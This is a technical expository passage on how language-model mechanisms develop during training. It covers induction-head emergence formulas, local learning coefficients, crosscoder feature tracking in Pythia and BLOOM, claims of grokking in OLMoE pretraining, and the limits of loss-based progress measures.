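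Induction heads also form in larger models, but in different layers. Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer of small attention-only models and mostly in the second-to-last layer of five- and six-layer models with MLPs. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most formed in the first half of the network. A researcher therefore has to compute the score for every head.

The score also describes only where a head attends, so two other measures cover the output. Logit attribution measures how much a head's output directly raises the logit of the correct token, but it misses effects that pass through later layers. Associative recall measures how often the whole model predicts the repeated token correctly, and this accuracy tends to improve slightly later than the other two measures.

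A high prefix-matching score doesn't show that induction heads produce all in-context learning. A model given a few solved examples of a task can often solve the next one, and some researchers attribute this mainly to function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task. If they are right, the prefix-matching score would accurately track the formation of induction heads but would be a poor measure of when the model learned to use solved examples.

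### When induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a formula that gives the time of formation before training starts. They trained models with 50 to 350 million weights on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size B (the number of sequences in each update) and the context size C (the length of each sequence). They also analysed published models with up to 7 billion weights. For each run they fitted straight segments to the highest prefix-matching score of any head and took the first bend as the moment of emergence. Model size had no significant effect. The fit was

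updates until emergence = 573,800 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

The values below are calculated from this formula.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates until emergence | Tokens until emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 16 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

Doubling the batch size makes the heads form after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens.

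Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Part of that agreement is built in, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, and the prediction also includes B and C. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the formula to the same runs.

The last row of the table is for Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints from throughout training. Howe found that induction heads in five Pythia models formed between consecutive checkpoints at 1.07 billion and about 2.1 billion tokens, while previous-token heads were already present at the earlier one. The formula's estimate of 820 million tokens is therefore somewhat early, but it has the right order of magnitude. The formula also gives the same estimate for every random seed, so it can't replace Howe's forecasts for individual runs.

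Aoyama and colleagues then varied the training text. They defined frequency as the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the same sequence, and reliability as the chance that the token which followed it the first time follows it again. Across 60 small models, the boundary between forming induction heads and failing to form them lay near

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, reliability has to be about 0.37 if a tenth of the tokens are repeats, and about 0.89 if only one in a hundred is. Reliability matters more than the total amount of repetition. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 produced induction heads, while text with the values swapped did not, although both contain the same number of repeated pairs.

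In artificial text where each word was independent of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even at the highest level of repetition. Other measures showed partial copying in some of these models, so the conclusion depends on the measure.

### Stages found without a mechanism

The local learning coefficient, λ, requires no knowledge of heads or algorithms. It describes how quickly V(ε), the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is less than ε above it, shrinks as ε decreases. For small ε, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ.

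| Loss near the minimum | Weights with loss below ε | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| w² | an interval of length 2 · ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | an interval of length 2 · ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | a disc of area π · ε | 1 |
| the same for every w | the whole range of w | 0 |

An ordinary bowl in d weights has a coefficient of d/2, and weights that hardly affect the loss add little or nothing. The coefficient therefore works as a count of how many weights the current solution depends on, which makes it a measure of complexity. For a real network, researchers take a noisy random walk around the current weights and record how far the loss rises on average. With n for the number of training examples, the usual estimate is

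coefficient ≈ (n / ln n) · (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the local learning coefficient throughout the training of small language models and of transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. They placed stage boundaries where the coefficient's curve levels off, then used separate measures of behaviour and structure to find what changed within each stage. In a two-layer language model, the stages roughly matched learning which words follow each other, learning longer phrases, forming previous-token heads and forming induction heads.

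That match is good evidence that the coefficient responds to real changes in the network, because the boundaries came from the loss surface alone. But the names of the stages came from the other measures, which existed only because researchers already understood induction heads. As Howe notes, Hoogland and colleagues detected the stages retrospectively, so their result does not show that the coefficient can predict a transition. Also, the coefficient's definition strictly applies only at a minimum, and a mid-training checkpoint is usually not at one.

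A single number for the whole network can hide the order in which its parts develop. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) computes the local learning coefficient for the weights of one head and on one kind of text. In a two-layer model with two induction heads, the curves computed on code show one head developing several thousand steps after the other. The highest prefix-matching score across all heads would have shown only the first head's development.

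### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

Automated methods try to find the components as well as track them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector of hidden activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call these directions features and interpret each one by reading the texts that activate it. Autoencoders trained on different checkpoints produce unrelated lists, so researchers can't use them to tell whether a feature at one checkpoint is the same as a feature at another.

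A crosscoder solves this by learning one list of features for several checkpoints. Each feature has a single strength for a given piece of text but its own direction at each checkpoint. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how models learn subject-verb agreement. Their method for the Pythia model with about a billion weights has four steps.

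1. Choose the checkpoints. Accuracy on agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, and the activity in the middle layer changed over the same period. Bayazit and colleagues picked checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, the last being the end of training.

2. Train a crosscoder on two or three of these checkpoints. It sees the middle-layer activity of each checkpoint on 400 million tokens of the model's own training text. It learns 16,384 features that reconstruct the activity at every checkpoint while using as few of them at a time as possible.

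3. Estimate what each feature contributes. For a sentence such as "The keys are", the researchers compute the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one. A feature's indirect effect is the increase in this difference when its strength is set to zero. An effect of 0.4 means that removing the feature makes the wrong verb about 1.5 times as likely relative to the right one. Testing thousands of features one by one is slow, so they approximate the effect from gradients.

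4. Compare the checkpoints. With IE_c for a feature's indirect effect at checkpoint c, its relative indirect effect there is

|IE_c| / Σ |IE|, summed over the checkpoints in the crosscoder

Each feature's shares then add up to 1. Four features from the crosscoder covering the last three checkpoints show the general pattern.

| What activates the feature | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
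|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features mostly detected particular word pieces, and later ones detected grammatical classes. New features kept appearing after accuracy levelled off at 4 billion tokens. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, the features that mattered most for agreement overlapped more between languages at the end of training, especially between languages written in Latin script. Most of the overlap between Hindi and the other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets.

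The shares omit the size and direction of an effect, both of which a progress measure would need. Even a feature with a small effect can have a large share if the total is small. Because the shares use absolute values, a feature that helps by 0.3 at one checkpoint and hurts by 0.3 at another gets a share of one half at each, the same as a feature that helps equally at both.

The crosscoder also fails to capture some of the model's activity. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced the middle-layer activity with its reconstruction, the loss on ordinary text rose by up to about 0.2 in most cases, and by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training. A rise of 0.2 means that the probability of the correct next token falls by about 18% on a typical prediction. They list other limits, including subjective labels, dependence on the choice of checkpoints, and the difficulty of interpreting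 features from early checkpoints.

Features have the same hindsight problem as key frequencies in modular addition. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines the matrix that turns hidden states into logits in a Pythia model with 160 million weights. An autoencoder trained on the final checkpoint reconstructed the final matrix but failed on early ones. Training a separate autoencoder at each of 32 checkpoints fixed the reconstruction, but these autoencoders used far more features at a time and did not share a common list of features. Dictionaries spanning the checkpoints gave one list that worked both early and late, but they needed many more parameters.

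Other studies follow whole circuits instead of single features. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues repeated circuit discovery across checkpoints and model sizes, and reported that the analyses are consistent across training and scale. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) applies the approach to grammar.

### Claims of grokking during pretraining

Grokking in the strict sense seems unlikely in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Most models see each text about once, and the small transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok when every batch contained new examples.

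*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) reports a local form of grokking, based on ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. Each layer of the model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

Li and colleagues counted a training text as memorized from the first checkpoint after which its loss stayed low and close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. Benchmark scores started to rise steadily only after the model had memorized a good deal of text, and this happened later for mathematics and code than for common sense and chemistry. They say that pretraining does not show grokking across the whole data set, in which the model would memorize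 most texts together and improve on most test answers together.

They then looked for grokking in parts of the data. They grouped training texts by when the model memorized them and benchmark questions by when its answers became consistently correct, then paired text groups with question groups of similar content. In the four pairs they show, all from mathematics, accuracy on the questions rose sharply well after the loss on the matching texts had leveled off.

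Sorting the questions into groups produces much of this leap. If a tenth of the questions become correct at each of the ten checkpoints, overall accuracy rises steadily, but accuracy within each group jumps from 0 to 100% at a single checkpoint. The delay between the texts and the questions is a real measurement, but it depends on how the groups were matched. The analysis also leaves out most questions that the model never learned to answer.

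The definition of "memorized" is also unusual here, and it doesn't identify a memorizing circuit. A common phrase can have a low loss because the model has learned general patterns of language, even if it has never seen that text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may settle on texts the model hasn't trained on yet, and that earlier work might have counted this as generalization.

Their two progress measures describe the routes that texts take through the experts. The first is the edit distance between the routes of two texts, meaning the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. The second, pathway consistency, measures how smoothly a text's choice of experts changes from layer to layer. After memorization, the routes of different texts became more alike and each route became smoother, although the loss hardly changed. A low edit distance doesn't by itself indicate progress,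 because nearly all texts also shared a route at the start of training.

Across the four areas, edit distance correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98 and consistency at 0.92 to 0.99, while training loss tracked accuracy poorly and erratically. (The printed formula for consistency gives lower values for smoother routes, so the positive correlations must refer to the reversed scale.) These correlations rest on very few points, because Li and colleagues used only the checkpoints after accuracy had begun to rise. The rank correlations they report include 0.949, 0.975 and 0.986, which are exactly the values that four, five and six perfectly ordered checkpoints give, respectively, when two have the same accuracy. Over so few points, any two quantities that mostly rise or fall will correlate strongly.

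Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote in the same year that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had been unsuccessful, and that in large-scale training the test curve usually follows the training curve closely. The local result does not contradict them, because it is not presented as standard grokking. They also accept a weaker claim that fits the OLMoE data better, which is that some abilities, such as performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, can keep improving after ordinary validation performance has levelled off.

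### The unexplained remainder

In modular addition, whatever the Fourier waves did not explain had to be memorization or noise. In a language model, the part that a known circuit does not explain also includes grammar, facts, the topic of the text and any general rules that nobody has identified.

An invented example shows how this undermines excluded loss. A model chooses among 50,257 tokens, and the correct token's logit is 14 higher than every other token's. Induction heads contribute 8 of the 14, and the rest of the model contributes 6. That 6 comes from having stored this exact passage in model A, and from grammar and topic in model B. The example also includes a new passage of the same kind, which repeats a name too. The losses are calculated from these numbers.

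| Model and text | Full loss | Only induction kept | Induction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, passage from training | 0.04 | 2.88 | 4.83 |
| A, new passage | 2.88 | 2.88 | 10.8 |
| B, new passage | 0.04 | 2.88 | 4.83 |

The two models give identical results in all three columns on the training passage, although only one has memorized the text. Testing on a new passage distinguishes them, but the full loss on that passage does too, and computing it requires no knowledge of induction. Restricted loss is also less informative here, because induction is only part of the solution and the restricted loss for model B stays at 2.88 however well the model has learned. In modular addition, restricted loss ended below the full loss, which showed that the account of the algorithm was complete.

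Real models are harder because their logits do not divide neatly into 8 and 6. Removing a head changes the input to every later layer, and those layers may compensate or fail in ways that have little to do with what the head contributed.

Crosscoders don't remove the problem. The loss measured after replacing a model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction is a kind of restricted loss, with the full set of learned features in place of the algorithm. If this loss is high at an early checkpoint, the features may not have formed yet, or they may exist in directions that the crosscoder did not learn. The missing 0.2 could likewise consist of noise, memorized text or general rules that the features don't capture.

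Researchers don't have to explain the rest of the model when they can build a test that only the known mechanism can pass. A repeated sequence of random tokens tests induction this way, because memorized passages and grammar don't help predict the tokens. Accuracy on the repeated half then measures induction, much as restricted loss measures the algorithm for addition. For most abilities, such as answering a question about chemistry, several mechanisms can produce the right answer, and nobody yet knows how to write a test that only one of them can pass.
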